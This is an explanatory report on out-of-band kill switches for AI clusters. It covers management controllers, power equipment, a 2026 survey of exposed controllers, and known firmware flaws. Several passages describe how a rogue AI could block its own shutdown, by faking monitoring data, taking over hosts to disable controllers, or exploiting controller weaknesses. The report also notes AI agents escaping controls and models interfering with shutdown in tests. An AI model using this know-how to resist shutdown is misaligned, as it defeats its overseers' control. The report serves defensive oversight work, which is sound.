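# Out-of-Band Shutdown and Control Channels for Frontier AI Clusters

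## What an out-of-band off-switch is and what it must do

An out-of-band off-switch stops a computer through a path that bypasses its operating system and ordinary network. Data centers have long had such paths so that administrators can restart machines that have crashed and stopped responding. The same paths could also let the people responsible for an AI system stop it if it kept running or acting against their instructions (a "rogue workload"), without relying on any software the system could affect.

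Interest in the idea grew quickly in 2026. In September, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the heads of several AI companies backed a call for slower development, a co-founder of Anthropic suggested mandatory kill switches, and a bill on the subject was already before Congress. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that a factory has one big lever as its kill switch, but that for AI such a lever is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Today's AI systems instead have separate controls, each attached to a different part of a very large system.

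### The layers of a cluster

A frontier AI cluster is a group of computers that trains or runs the most capable AI models. Its basic part is the accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Several accelerators share a server with ordinary processors and an operating system, and together these make up the host. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a layout for customers using the chipmaker's Rubin chips, puts eight GPUs in each server and eight servers in each rack. A full rack draws about 225 kilowatts. The largest published size has 1,152 servers and 9,216 GPUs.

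Other racks are closer to a single machine. The one in Lenovo's *Rack front view* has eighteen trays of processors and GPUs, nine trays of switches that link the GPUs together, and six or eight power shelves that can each deliver up to 33 kilowatts.

The biggest sites are much larger than these layouts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the power available to the computing equipment at each large site. It ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. At 225 kilowatts a rack, 1,037 megawatts would feed roughly 4,600 racks. An off-switch for a whole site therefore has to reach thousands of racks or act at a point upstream of them all.

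Several networks run between the racks. In NVIDIA's Rubin wiring plan, *Network Fabrics*, a very fast network joins the accelerators so that thousands of them can work on one model, and a storage network feeds them data. The in-band network carries user logins, job scheduling, and traffic to and from the outside world. The management network, which ordinary users have no reason to touch, connects to the network switches, the storage, the power shelves, the power distribution units (PDUs) that feed electricity to the machines in a rack, and the management controller in every server. This controller is a small separate computer that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), operates apart from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down.

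Everything in the cluster depends on the power supply, which consists of a grid connection, usually backed up by batteries and generators, and at some sites a power plant. The version of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for GB200 racks adds a connection to the building management system, because power and cooling have become so demanding that the cluster and the building need to exchange information.

### In-band and out-of-band control

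In-band control uses the same software and network as the workload. To end a training run, for example, an operator ordinarily logs in and tells the job scheduler to cancel it. The scheduler sends the order over the in-band network to a program on each server, and the operating system there ends the run. Tools for individual chips can also be in-band. Lenovo's *Management options* lists NVIDIA's standard GPU utility as in-band, alongside a management controller with its own interface.

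In out-of-band control, the operator sends a power-off command over the management network to each server's management controller. The controller turns off the host even if the host's software has crashed or would block the command.

An out-of-band network can still share equipment with the ordinary network. *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), covers designs ranging from a separate set of cables and switches to a virtual partition on shared ones. NSA considers physical separation the most secure option and the most expensive. With a virtual partition, management traffic can leak onto the ordinary network. NSA also warns that designers often overlook that both networks may rely on the same login and logging services. An intruder who takes over a shared login server on the ordinary network can use it to reach the management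 network.

NVIDIA's own designs only partly separate the management network from other traffic. NVIDIA describes the management network in the Rubin design as physically and logically isolated, but on the same page it runs storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic as virtual networks over a common physical one. Both descriptions are probably accurate for different parts of the network, since a server's management port has its own cable and first switch, but its traffic merges with the rest further up. The B300 edition of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* puts nearly the whole Ethernet system on one physical network, divided into virtual partitions. In the GB200 design, NVIDIA also gives the cluster's management software a route from the in-band side to the out-of-band devices, so that it can read their sensors and control them.

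That is sensible engineering for common failures, such as a crashed server or a bad update. A customer worried about an intelligent adversary inside the cluster might want something stricter and would have to pay for it.

### Why software may not be enough

Software is usually enough to stop a model. A company that controls the servers can do so easily, and Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." The emergency controls that AI companies are building are mostly software. OpenAI overhauled its response after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff,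 who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic.

A cancel command passes through a login service, a scheduler, a network and an operating system, and a capable agent with enough access might influence any of them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent could take over the computer systems that carry the stop order, or show its operators false monitoring data so that nobody gives the order. They add that several safeguards failing at once need not be a coincidence, since an adversarial system would try to cause this. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also expect software controls on computing to be easier to subvert than other kinds. In tests,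 some AI models have interfered with instructions to shut them down.

This is a reason to want at least one off-switch that works even if the model it stops misbehaves. It does not show that a model running today could defeat a determined operator at a large company.

Moving the switch into hardware leaves other problems unsolved. Someone still has to notice that something is wrong, and Axios reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The AI system also has to be running on the machines the switch controls. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The case for an out-of-band switch is therefore strongest when a dangerous system runs on known hardware and cannot quickly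 move elsewhere.

### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies kill switches by level, owner and action. The levels run from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. The owner is whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order, who need not be the company that made or owns the AI. The action may be narrow or broad, such as blocking a single network address or cutting the connections between many.

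The right response depends on the incident. Blocking an internet address or withdrawing access may be enough to stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures at once, and the people who control those measures may have to coordinate.

Management controllers, PDUs, locks inside chips and the building's power supply are all at the physical end of this scheme, but they differ in how much they shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a physical switch can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Turning off a single server through its management controller may disturb fewer people than revoking a credential that a thousand customers share. Colgan and colleagues treat disconnecting grid power as the last resort. Their six-step ladder starts with monitoring, followed by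 cutting network access and revoking credentials. Next, the developer shuts down the model, then the data center operator shuts down the facility, and then network companies are compelled to cut it off. Finally, a utility disconnects the power, which they call the least precise and costliest step.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, grade measures for doing so by technological readiness. They give their top grade, meaning no technological hurdles, to data center controls, which they say include kill switches for chips. They give their lowest grade, meaning not even a working prototype exists, to special governance mechanisms inside the hardware. These grades are preliminary estimates and cover only the technology, so a switch that is easy to build could still fail because the person who holds it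 is asleep, unwilling or cut off from it.

### Five questions for any switch

*Who can operate it?* At the largest sites, the model's developer often does not own the building. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic as the user; at Stargate Abilene in Texas, the owner is Oracle and the user is OpenAI. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site. Where the owner and user are different companies, the people most likely to notice that a model is misbehaving may have to call the people who can cut its power. Whoever controls the switch must also be willing to use it. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives do not favor using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses them money and sets them back against competitors.

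An off-switch that looks independent on a diagram can still fail along with everything else if it depends on the system it must stop. The dependence may be a shared cable, a shared login server, or a management program that runs on the cluster itself. It may also be physical, if the door locks or telephones that staff need are on the same network.

*How fast and how complete is it?* Speed includes the time people take to decide, and OpenAI's 30 minutes is a long time for software. Completeness is harder to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Switching off one server does not stop copies of the model on other servers, and cutting the grid connection may only start the generators. Under Nitzberg's proposal, each chip would stop unless it received a message every minute. This kind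 of dead-man's switch does not depend on a stop order getting through, but every chip must have it and nobody must be able to forge the message.

After a shutdown order, there must be a way to confirm that the machines are off. A status page is poor evidence if the software might be reporting falsely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes signs that an outsider could check. An unplugged data center draws no power from the grid, and thermal imaging may help to confirm that it is idle, provided the inspector also knows what generators are on the site. For individual chips or servers, the evidence would come from cameras or physical inspection. Checking is easier when AI machines do not share a building with other computers. Shutdown is easier too, because cutting power to a mixed site also stops customers' other work there.

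The last question is *who else could use it or block it?* A channel that can turn off thousands of servers remotely is valuable to a thief, a saboteur or a hostile government, and CISA already warns that a poorly secured management controller can give an intruder access below the operating system. The AI system itself could also be an intruder. Answering the five questions together involves trade-offs. Giving more people the power to stop a cluster makes it more likely that someone will act in time, but also that someone will act by mistake or under pressure. A chip that halts when it stops receiving messages is hard to keep running against its owner's wishes, but anyone who can block those messages can also halt it.

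## Switching off GPU servers through their management controllers

Two NVIDIA products show how management controllers switch off AI hardware. The DGX H100 is a single server with eight GPUs. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack with the same mix of trays as the Lenovo rack described earlier. Each of its eighteen compute trays holds four GPUs, for a total of 72 (NVIDIA, 2025). Each compute tray also runs its own operating system and has its own controller, so it can be switched off like a separate server.

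### A second computer on the board

A management controller has its own processor, memory and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). *Cnuas* (Janjua, O'Connell and Penica, 2026), a software imitation of an AI rack, runs real controller firmware on an emulated chip. The firmware starts a Linux system, separate from the server's main one, with programs that read sensors, answer network requests and switch the server's power.

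The controller runs on standby power, a small supply that is live whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the host and keeps running after the host stops. This is why NVIDIA warns technicians that the power button does not turn a system off completely. When power returns to a GB200 rack, the controllers take about two minutes to start, and the administrator later uses them to turn on the compute trays.

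According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, administrators use a controller not only to switch the power but also to change low-level settings, install firmware and operate the server's screen and keyboard remotely, which is why a flaw in one is so serious. This broad access also makes the controller a possible place for safeguards. In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest replacing the controller with a module that enforces rules on how the chips are used.

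### From the command to the power circuit

Administrators send commands to controllers using one of two standards, IPMI or the newer Redfish. The industry body DMTF defines Redfish in *DSP0266 1.15.0* as a remote interface that works across manufacturers. Geissler's *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (2020) matches the power commands of the two standards for OpenBMC, an open-source controller firmware. Each standard has a command for an orderly shutdown and another for an immediate power-off, and the two immediate commands trigger the same action inside the controller.

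IPMI and Redfish therefore both switch the server off through the same controller. Having both gives an operator some protection against a bug in one of them, but none if the controller fails. They can also share logins. On the DGX B300, a later eight-GPU server, IPMI users with the right privileges can also use Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*.

In a GB200 cluster, the shutdown command usually starts in NVIDIA's cluster management software, which runs on a server called the head node. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* instructs the administrator to register each tray's controller with this software, which then sends the tray's power commands to that controller over Redfish, unless the administrator chooses IPMI. The command crosses the management network to a switch at the top of the rack and enters the tray through the controller's own port.

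The controller checks the sender's login and permissions, then changes the voltage on signal lines that run to the host's power circuit. The circuit cuts the host's power, and another line, usually called "power good", changes to show that the power is off. Janjua and colleagues reproduce this exchange in their emulated rack, with a virtual server in place of the real one. This is good evidence of how the software works, but not of how often the circuits on a real board fail.

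A controller can accept a power command and still fail to carry it out. Lenovo's *POST*, a page of instructions for programmers, says to wait five seconds after the server accepts the command and then check whether its power state has changed. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* requires the firmware to either deliver the requested result or log an error.

The power reading is harder for a workload to falsify than an ordinary status page because it comes from electrical signals on the board. The workload would have to corrupt the controller or the management software that collects the readings, not merely misreport what the operating system is doing.

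### Graceful and forced shutdown

In a graceful shutdown, the controller sends a request to the host's operating system, which closes its programs, finishes writing files and turns the machine off. In a forced shutdown, the controller cuts the host's power without waiting. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* lists both for the GB200. The IPMI standard, as Geissler quotes it, describes its forced command as meant for "emergency" use.

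The graceful command travels out of band, but it works only if the host's operating system acts on it. An operating system that has crashed or is controlled by a rogue workload may never do so. The command also gives the workload notice of the shutdown. If an AI system no longer follows instructions, only the forced command really works as an out-of-band off-switch.

Operators still have good reasons to prefer a graceful shutdown. A forced power-off can damage files that the host was writing, and it destroys any work since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training progress). On a large training run, losing even a few minutes of work is expensive. Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss, so a company that makes them has less reason to hesitate before forcing a shutdown. NVIDIA advertises fast checkpointing in its Mission Control software, which runs GB200 clusters.

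### What stays on and what can come back

Cutting the host's power wipes its working memory but leaves its drives intact. Most checkpoints are on shared storage that stays on elsewhere in the data center, and some may be on drives inside the trays. The model can therefore run again once someone loads a copy onto working machines.

When hardware fails during a job, NVIDIA's Mission Control isolates the faulty part, moves the work to healthy servers and restarts it "without manual intervention". Such software may treat a server that an operator has deliberately switched off much like a broken one. If an operator switches off only the servers running a rogue job, the job could be running on others a few minutes later. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop the scheduler too or switch off every server it could use.

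Anyone with the right login can also turn the servers back on remotely, because standby power keeps the management controller running. This helps operators recover from a false alarm, but it also lets an intruder who has the login reverse a shutdown. NVIDIA provides three settings for what a tray does when power returns after an outage: stay off, return to its previous state, or turn on. With the last setting, a tray that an operator had switched off would start by itself after the next power cut.

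When a GB200 tray starts, it checks over the network for operating system updates and installs them before it finishes booting. Administrators keep the master copies on the head node. This helps operators bring machines back with clean software, as long as nobody has tampered with the head node.

An administrator can cut power more fully by switching off the power shelves, the units that convert the building's supply to low-voltage current for the whole rack. This also turns off the controllers, so nobody can use them to restart the trays. In the first part of NVIDIA's procedure for a complete restart of a GB200 rack, the administrator switches off all the shelves, in parallel if desired, waits three to five minutes for stored charge to drain, and checks that neither the operating systems nor the controllers respond on the network.

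Redundant power shelves make the rack harder to switch off. It draws about 120 kilowatts and has eight shelves rated at 33 kilowatts each, so any four can carry the full load. NVIDIA intends this so that the rack can survive the loss of a power feed, but a shutdown command that reaches only half the shelves might not stop any GPUs.

The check at the end also can't always confirm that a machine is off, because a machine that does not answer may be off or the management network may be down. A controller can report that its host is off only while it has standby power. If the controller has lost power too, the operator has to look for other evidence, such as the rack's power draw.

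Cutting power to some machines requires someone at the cabinet. Staff operate the cabinet breakers on HPE's Cray EX supercomputers manually, according to HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets*. Opening the breakers also turns off the cabinet's controllers, but the 480-volt bars that feed the cabinet stay live until someone disconnects the building supply. For its GB200 rack, NVIDIA makes the customer responsible for fitting an easy-to-reach main disconnect that cuts power to the entire rack.

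### Dedicated and shared ports

A controller's independence depends largely on how it connects to the network. The DGX H100 has a one-gigabit port just for the controller, which NVIDIA lists separately from the much faster cards for storage and in-band management. A GB200 compute tray has three such ports, one for the tray's controller and one for the controller on each of its two BlueField network cards.

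Qumulo, a storage company, tells customers to connect these ports to a separate switch so they can still reach their servers when the data network has problems. This is expensive because a cluster with 12,500 servers needs at least 12,500 extra cables and as many switch ports.

A shared port avoids this expense. The controller sends its traffic through a network card that the host also uses, often using a standard called NC-SI, which NVIDIA says its BlueField controller software supports. The controller is still a separate computer with separate power, but its messages depend on the host's cable, card and switch. If the cable or switch fails, the operator loses both the connection to the server and the means of turning it off. Heavy traffic from the workload might also delay a command. An attacker who has broken into the ordinary network can also reach the controller more easily than if it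 had a separate network.

This tradeoff is often acceptable for restarting crashed servers, since crashes rarely disable the network card, but it is a poor one for a shutdown switch meant to work against an adversary on the host.

Even with a dedicated port, the host can still change the controller's settings. On the DGX H100, an administrator logged in to the host's operating system can change the controller's network address, as NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* explains. On Qumulo's servers, an administrator on the host can also manage the controller's user accounts, according to the company's instructions. These functions are useful for setting up a new machine, but software with full administrator rights on the host might be able to use them to cut operators off from the controller.

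How likely this is depends on the server's settings and the workload's permissions. Most AI workloads should have nothing close to full control of the host. But an operator would want the controller precisely when an agent had taken over the host, so the link between the host and the controller deserves attention.

### An illustration with 12,500 controllers

The reliability of one controller is a poor guide to the reliability of a fleet. As an illustration, suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, so turning them all off takes 12,500 controllers. Suppose also that each controller carries out a forced power-off 99.9% of the time and that failures are independent.

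On average, 12,500 × 0.001 = 12.5 servers, or 100 GPUs, would stay on. The number would vary between attempts, usually from 6 to 19 servers. The chance that every server turns off at the first attempt is 0.999 to the power 12,500, or about one in 270,000. For a 50% chance of that, each controller would have to work about 99.9945% of the time.

Trays with four GPUs would need 25,000 controllers. At the same reliability, about 25 trays would stay on, which is again 100 GPUs.

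Whether 100 remaining GPUs matter depends on what they are running. A training run spread across the whole cluster would stop, because it needs the other 99,900. But many large trained models fit on one eight-GPU server, so a dozen remaining servers could run a dozen copies.

Still, this is the easy case, because any servers that stayed on would do so for ordinary reasons, such as a broken controller, a loose cable, or a controller that someone reset to factory settings and no longer accepts the usual login. The operator would see which servers had not confirmed that they were off, repeat the command, and send technicians to unplug the few that remained.

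Now suppose that a shared fault stops every controller in one attempt out of 1,000, and that all of them work in the other 999. Each controller is still 99.9% reliable, and the average number of servers left running is still 12.5, but the actual number is always either zero or 12,500. An operator who tested servers one at a time, on randomly chosen days, would measure 99.9% reliability in both cases and could not tell which kind of fleet they had.

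Firmware is one of several possible sources of such a fault in real clusters. Operators like to run the same version everywhere, and NVIDIA usually releases updates for all the components as a single package, so a bad update could reach the whole fleet. Buying servers from several manufacturers may not help much, because the firmware that NVIDIA's security team studied comes from one supplier, American Megatrends, and is widely used across the industry.

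The DGX H100's controller can check logins against a company's central directory, which saves administrators from managing thousands of separate passwords. If the directory is down, or an intruder has locked administrators out of it, they may lose their normal way into every controller at once. Local passwords on each controller avoid this, as long as they are not all the same and someone can find them quickly.

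The whole management network can also fail at once. In 2021, Facebook's backup management network went down along with its main network. In the GB300, the successor to the GB200, Lenovo connects every compute tray and switch tray in a rack to the management network through two switches. Losing both would cut off only that rack. But the paths from all the racks converge on the head node and the few switches around it, and a failure there could cut off the fleet.

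A person or an AI system that wanted to keep the machines running would try to cause such a fault deliberately by disabling the shared part, which is far less work than disabling 12,500 controllers. Success rates from routine restarts are therefore a poor guide to whether a shutdown would work during an attack. A way of cutting the power that uses none of the shared parts, such as the disconnect on each rack, would help, but using the disconnects is slow on a large site. The 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 GB200 racks, and at one minute per rack, ten technicians would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

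### Published times and drills

AI companies do not appear to have published how long it takes to power off an entire fleet through its controllers, or the results of any drill. They may well run such tests privately, but outsiders must rely mostly on product manuals and experiments on related problems.

The closest experiment, reported in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), tested power saving. Electricity grid partners sent a GPU cluster of about 130 kilowatts a surprise emergency signal, modeled on a past incident in which the grid suddenly lost generation. The cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In further experiments, it cut power use by 40% in about a minute while its most important jobs kept running.

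This shows that a cluster can respond to an unannounced outside order in well under a minute. But 130 kilowatts is little more than the draw of one GB200 rack. The cluster's own software also carried out the order, by slowing or delaying low-priority jobs, and nothing in the cluster resisted. A forced power-off of thousands of racks would differ in all three respects.

The five-second wait in Lenovo's manual suggests that a single server turns off almost at once. Draining a GB200 rack takes three to five minutes, according to NVIDIA's manual, and many racks need not take much longer than one because the shelves can be turned off in parallel. Restarting is slower. The waits in NVIDIA's full restart procedure total 12 to 14 minutes, not counting the time staff spend reconfiguring the switches and checking the GPUs. An operator deciding whether to shut down over a doubtful alarm has to take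 this delay into account.

The manuals support Barnett and colleagues' view that data center shutdown is technically easy, provided the operator cooperates and the controllers work. But Barnett and colleagues also say that the operator must first identify which hardware a rogue AI system is running on. A controller can turn off only its own server, so an operator who does not know where the system is must either search for it or turn off everything.

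## How exposed management controllers are: the 2026 runZero survey

Anyone with a valid login to a management controller can turn off its server, and sometimes people without one can too. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, HD Moore reported how often outsiders could get into these controllers. Moore has studied controllers since 2013 and runs runZero, a company that finds and checks the devices on its customers' networks.

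### What the survey counted

Moore's team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to list 170,869 addresses that seemed to belong to out-of-band equipment. The team then sent read-only queries to each address. Of the 126,151 machines that replied, 83,659 (about two thirds) were management controllers and 27,796 (22%) were decoys, which security researchers set up to look like vulnerable equipment to see who attacks it. Most of the rest were serial console servers, which give administrators remote access to text consoles, or devices that the scanner could not identify. The scan also found 875 PDUs.

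Decoys can badly distort a survey like this because their owners want them to look vulnerable. The scanner ran nine tests on each machine and treated it as a decoy if it met any of them. Some tests check for traces of known decoy software, and others for implausible behavior, such as a single address that appears to hold controllers from two makers, or a machine with far more open services than real controllers have. Moore dropped two other tests because they also caught real devices. The scanner recorded each decoy but did not check it for flaws. A carefully made decoy could still pass as a controller, so the figure of 83,659 may be slightly high.

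IPMI, the older of the two command standards, still responded on 40,634 of the machines. Of these, 24,129 (59.4%) gave out password-derived data without requiring a login. An attacker can test password guesses against this data on another computer, where no limit on failed logins applies. This will uncover a short or common password but should not uncover a long random one. Fewer machines had even weaker settings, with 7,614 accepting a login with no username and 697 accepting one with no password.

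The results from corporate networks were worse than those from the internet. In an anonymized sample of 130,448 devices, nearly all of them controllers, 72,996 answered IPMI, and 61,817 of those (about 85%) gave out password-derived data. Moore thinks the internet figures have a strong survivor bias, presumably because the weakest machines do not last long where anyone can attack them.

The corporate figures are more relevant to AI, since a well-run cluster keeps its controllers off the internet. But they mostly describe ordinary business servers of many ages. A new GPU cluster could be much better secured if it has a competent security team, though it could also be carelessly run. BTW Media reported that a separate scan by Lava, a data center security company, found exposed systems at an unnamed GPU provider, which later fixed them.

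### Why the published figures differ

Readers who look up the survey will find several conflicting numbers. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which announced the talk, gives a much smaller count than the final one. TechSpot reported a larger one, based on what Moore told journalists beforehand. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, covered the Lava scan, which is easy to confuse with Moore's.

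| Source | Controllers on the internet | Machines giving out password-derived data |
|---|---|---|
| runZero, announcement | Over 15,000 | Three in four of those answering IPMI |
| TechSpot | Over 86,000 | Up to 75,000 |
| Moore, main count | 83,659 | 24,129 |
| Moore, comparison with corporate networks | 82,455 | 23,288 |
| Plumb, on Lava's scan | 36,872, counting only those that expose IPMI | 24,650 |

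Some of the variation probably comes from timing, because Moore's team was still scanning and revising its methods in the weeks before the talk. The choice of denominator matters more. The 24,129 machines are 59.4% of those that responded to IPMI requests, but only 19% of everything that responded at all, including decoys.

Journalists also described the same percentage differently. TechSpot reported that 54% of the exposed controllers had at least one critical vulnerability, while TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that 54% had at least one of the flaws that Moore found. The figure of 75,000 is the hardest to reconcile with the slides, since even the larger of Moore's two counts has only 50,945 machines answering IPMI. The 75,000 may be an estimate of how many controllers contain the flaw, including those with IPMI switched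 off or blocked.

The safest estimate is that about 24,000 machines expose password-derived data. Lava's May scan and separate work by Moore's team produced totals within about 2% of each other.

### 123 new findings, with heavy use of AI

Moore's team also looked for new flaws. It collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers and confirmed 123 findings, of which Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. Most are useful only to someone who already has a login, but a few let an outsider in, and an attacker can combine the two kinds. By Moore's count, the share of devices an intruder could get into without a password rose with the new findings from 2% to 23% on the internet and from 8% to 29% inside companies. At the DEF CON conference a few days later, Moore also counted default and weak passwords and reported a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% inside companies.

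The team tested attacks on nine physical servers from two makers. For other products, it relied on emulated hardware or on reading the code. The makers were still working on fixes when Moore spoke, so Moore withheld the details. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. This matters for AI clusters because TechSpot lists NVIDIA among the companies with OpenBMC-based products affected by the flaws Moore reported.

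AI models did much of the work. Between July 1 and August 2, the team used 38 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) over 206 sessions. The models wrote only 161 million of these, and nearly all the rest was saved text that they read repeatedly. The team used half of the total to measure how common the flaws were and 6% to develop working attacks.

The team also gave the same controller firmware to eight models and checked their answers line by line against a list of twelve weaknesses. Six weaknesses appeared in all eight models' answers, while two others each appeared in only one. Models sometimes exaggerated a flaw or described a protection that did not exist. People rated the severity of each finding. The team also wrote up 396 failed experiments.

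A capable AI system trying to avoid being shut down could search for flaws in much the same way. Makers publish most of the firmware, and a system that already controlled some hardware could read it on that hardware without attracting much notice. It would need far fewer than 123 findings, since a single flaw might be enough if it worked on the controllers in its own cluster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that AI systems can already attack unfamiliar systems.

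Moore's month of work is weaker evidence than it looks for what an AI system could do alone, because experts chose the targets, discarded bad leads and had real servers to experiment on. An AI system inside a cluster might have no route to the management network, and a failed attack on a live controller could set off an alarm.

Operators can also look for flaws before attackers do, and they know exactly which controllers they own. The GPU cloud company CoreWeave has a team that attacks the company's own equipment to find weaknesses. In June 2026 the team reported a high-severity flaw that let someone with administrator rights run unauthorized commands on a controller, as Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* acknowledges. AI should make this kind of testing cheaper for defenders too. But after they find a flaw, the maker still has to write a fix and the operator has to install it on every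 server.

### Thirteen years of known weaknesses

The industry had been warned about most of these problems by 2013, when the security researcher Dan Farmer published a critique of IPMI. He warned that a controller can fully control its host's memory, that administrators share its passwords among many servers and seldom change them, and that an intruder on one server can reach the whole management network. Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online* reported that Moore, working with Farmer, found more than 100,000 vulnerable machines online that year. The US government issued an alert that summer.

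The flaw that gives out password-derived data has lasted because the IPMI 2.0 standard requires controllers to send that data. Manufacturers cannot patch it and still follow the standard, so operators have to turn IPMI off, block access to it, or use passwords that nobody can guess.

Password security has improved slowly. A California law led manufacturers to ship each controller with its own random password instead of one printed in every manual. runZero found that more owners than ever now keep that password, and that some of these passwords are short enough for an attacker to guess with modern GPUs. Over 9,000 of the controllers inside companies had default or common passwords.

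Attackers have used controllers in practice. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz found iLOBleed, a malicious program that had been in the controllers of HPE servers since about 2020. It could erase the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to replace the controller's firmware, the implant faked the update and remained in place. Reinstalling the server's operating system did not remove it either, because the controller's software is on a separate chip.

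An implant that can fake an update could perhaps also fake a shutdown by accepting the power-off command without carrying it out, then reporting that the host is off. There is no public evidence that iLOBleed did this.

In June 2025 CISA added the first management controller flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an outsider bypass the login in MegaRAC, the controller firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI). GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* records that CISA listed it on June 25 and set a July 16 deadline for fixing it. CISA did not say whether ransomware gangs had exploited it.

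AMI had patched a very similar flaw in 2023. *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, explains that the patch fixed the original flaw but that a new one with much the same effect appeared later. SecurityWeek reported Eclypsium's warning that attackers could use the 2023 flaws to take over millions of devices and even damage them physically.

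Meanwhile, NVIDIA's security team had done its own study of AMI firmware, finding 18 flaws and building working attacks for nine of them. This work was easier because the firmware lacked several protections against memory attacks that are standard in modern software. From the controller, the researchers then took control of the host's operating system without a login for it. NVIDIA and AMI worked together on fixes. This good outcome depended on a customer with unusual skill and a strong reason to look for flaws, since NVIDIA's own DGX H100 relies on a controller of this type.

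Digital signatures are meant to keep altered firmware out of a controller. In 2025 Supermicro acknowledged two flaws, found by researchers at the security company Binarly, in how some of its controllers check those signatures. An attacker who already had administrator rights might be able to install modified firmware. Someone who stole an administrator's password could then keep control of the machine even after the password was changed.

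An AI company that rents its GPUs takes on a further risk, because earlier customers may have used the same servers' controllers. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud and altered its controller, and IBM then put the machine back into service for other customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*.

### Blocking the switch

An attacker can defeat an off-switch by making the controller stop responding, without taking it over. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* describes an OpenBMC flaw that lets people on the network disrupt the controller's web service without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63457* (2026) describes a flaw that could make HPE's iLO 6 controllers unavailable. Both makers have released fixes.

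These two flaws scored 5.3 and 6.5 out of 10 for severity, which counts as medium. The scores are reasonable for everyday use, where losing access to a controller for an hour only delays an administrator's work, but they are misleading when a cluster must be shut down immediately. An operator who installs the patches with the highest scores first, as most do, could leave a flaw that blocks shutdown unpatched for months.

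### Networked power equipment

PDUs and UPS units are a possible backup because they can stop machines without using the machines' management controllers, but many are themselves networked computers with similar weaknesses. Nine of Moore's 123 findings concern Eaton, which makes both kinds of equipment, and runZero lists Raritan power devices among the affected products. In March 2022, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS units, often through default usernames and passwords.

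Taking over a PDU or UPS has larger consequences than taking over a single controller. A PDU feeds many servers, so an intruder who switches it off shuts down all of them and their controllers. Someone who takes over a UPS might be able to disable its backup power during a power cut.

The 875 exposed PDUs are a small part of Moore's total, and the count doesn't include PDUs on poorly protected internal networks. In the AI clusters described earlier, the PDUs are usually on the same management network as the controllers. If they also use the same logins, an intruder who gets into one may get into both, and the operator could lose the main shutdown method and its backup together.

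### When the host can reach the controller

On many server designs, software that controls the host can also reach the management controller from inside the server unless someone disables that link. A rogue workload that took over its host might therefore be able to disable the controller meant to shut it down. Securing the management network doesn't prevent this, because the traffic never crosses that network.

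Experts have changed their minds about how serious the problem is. Farmer described the relationship as one-sided, with the server "both blind and impotent against the BMC". runZero now says trust runs in both directions, so an attacker who compromises either side compromises both. Eclypsium likewise found that attackers could exploit the 2023 AMI flaws from a compromised host operating system as well as over the network.

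The danger grows if the controllers can reach one another over the network. An intruder could move from one host to its controller and then to the controllers of other servers, and runZero warns that a whole fleet could be compromised this way. In the earlier example of 12,500 servers, an AI system that had taken over a single host would then threaten the off switch for all of them.

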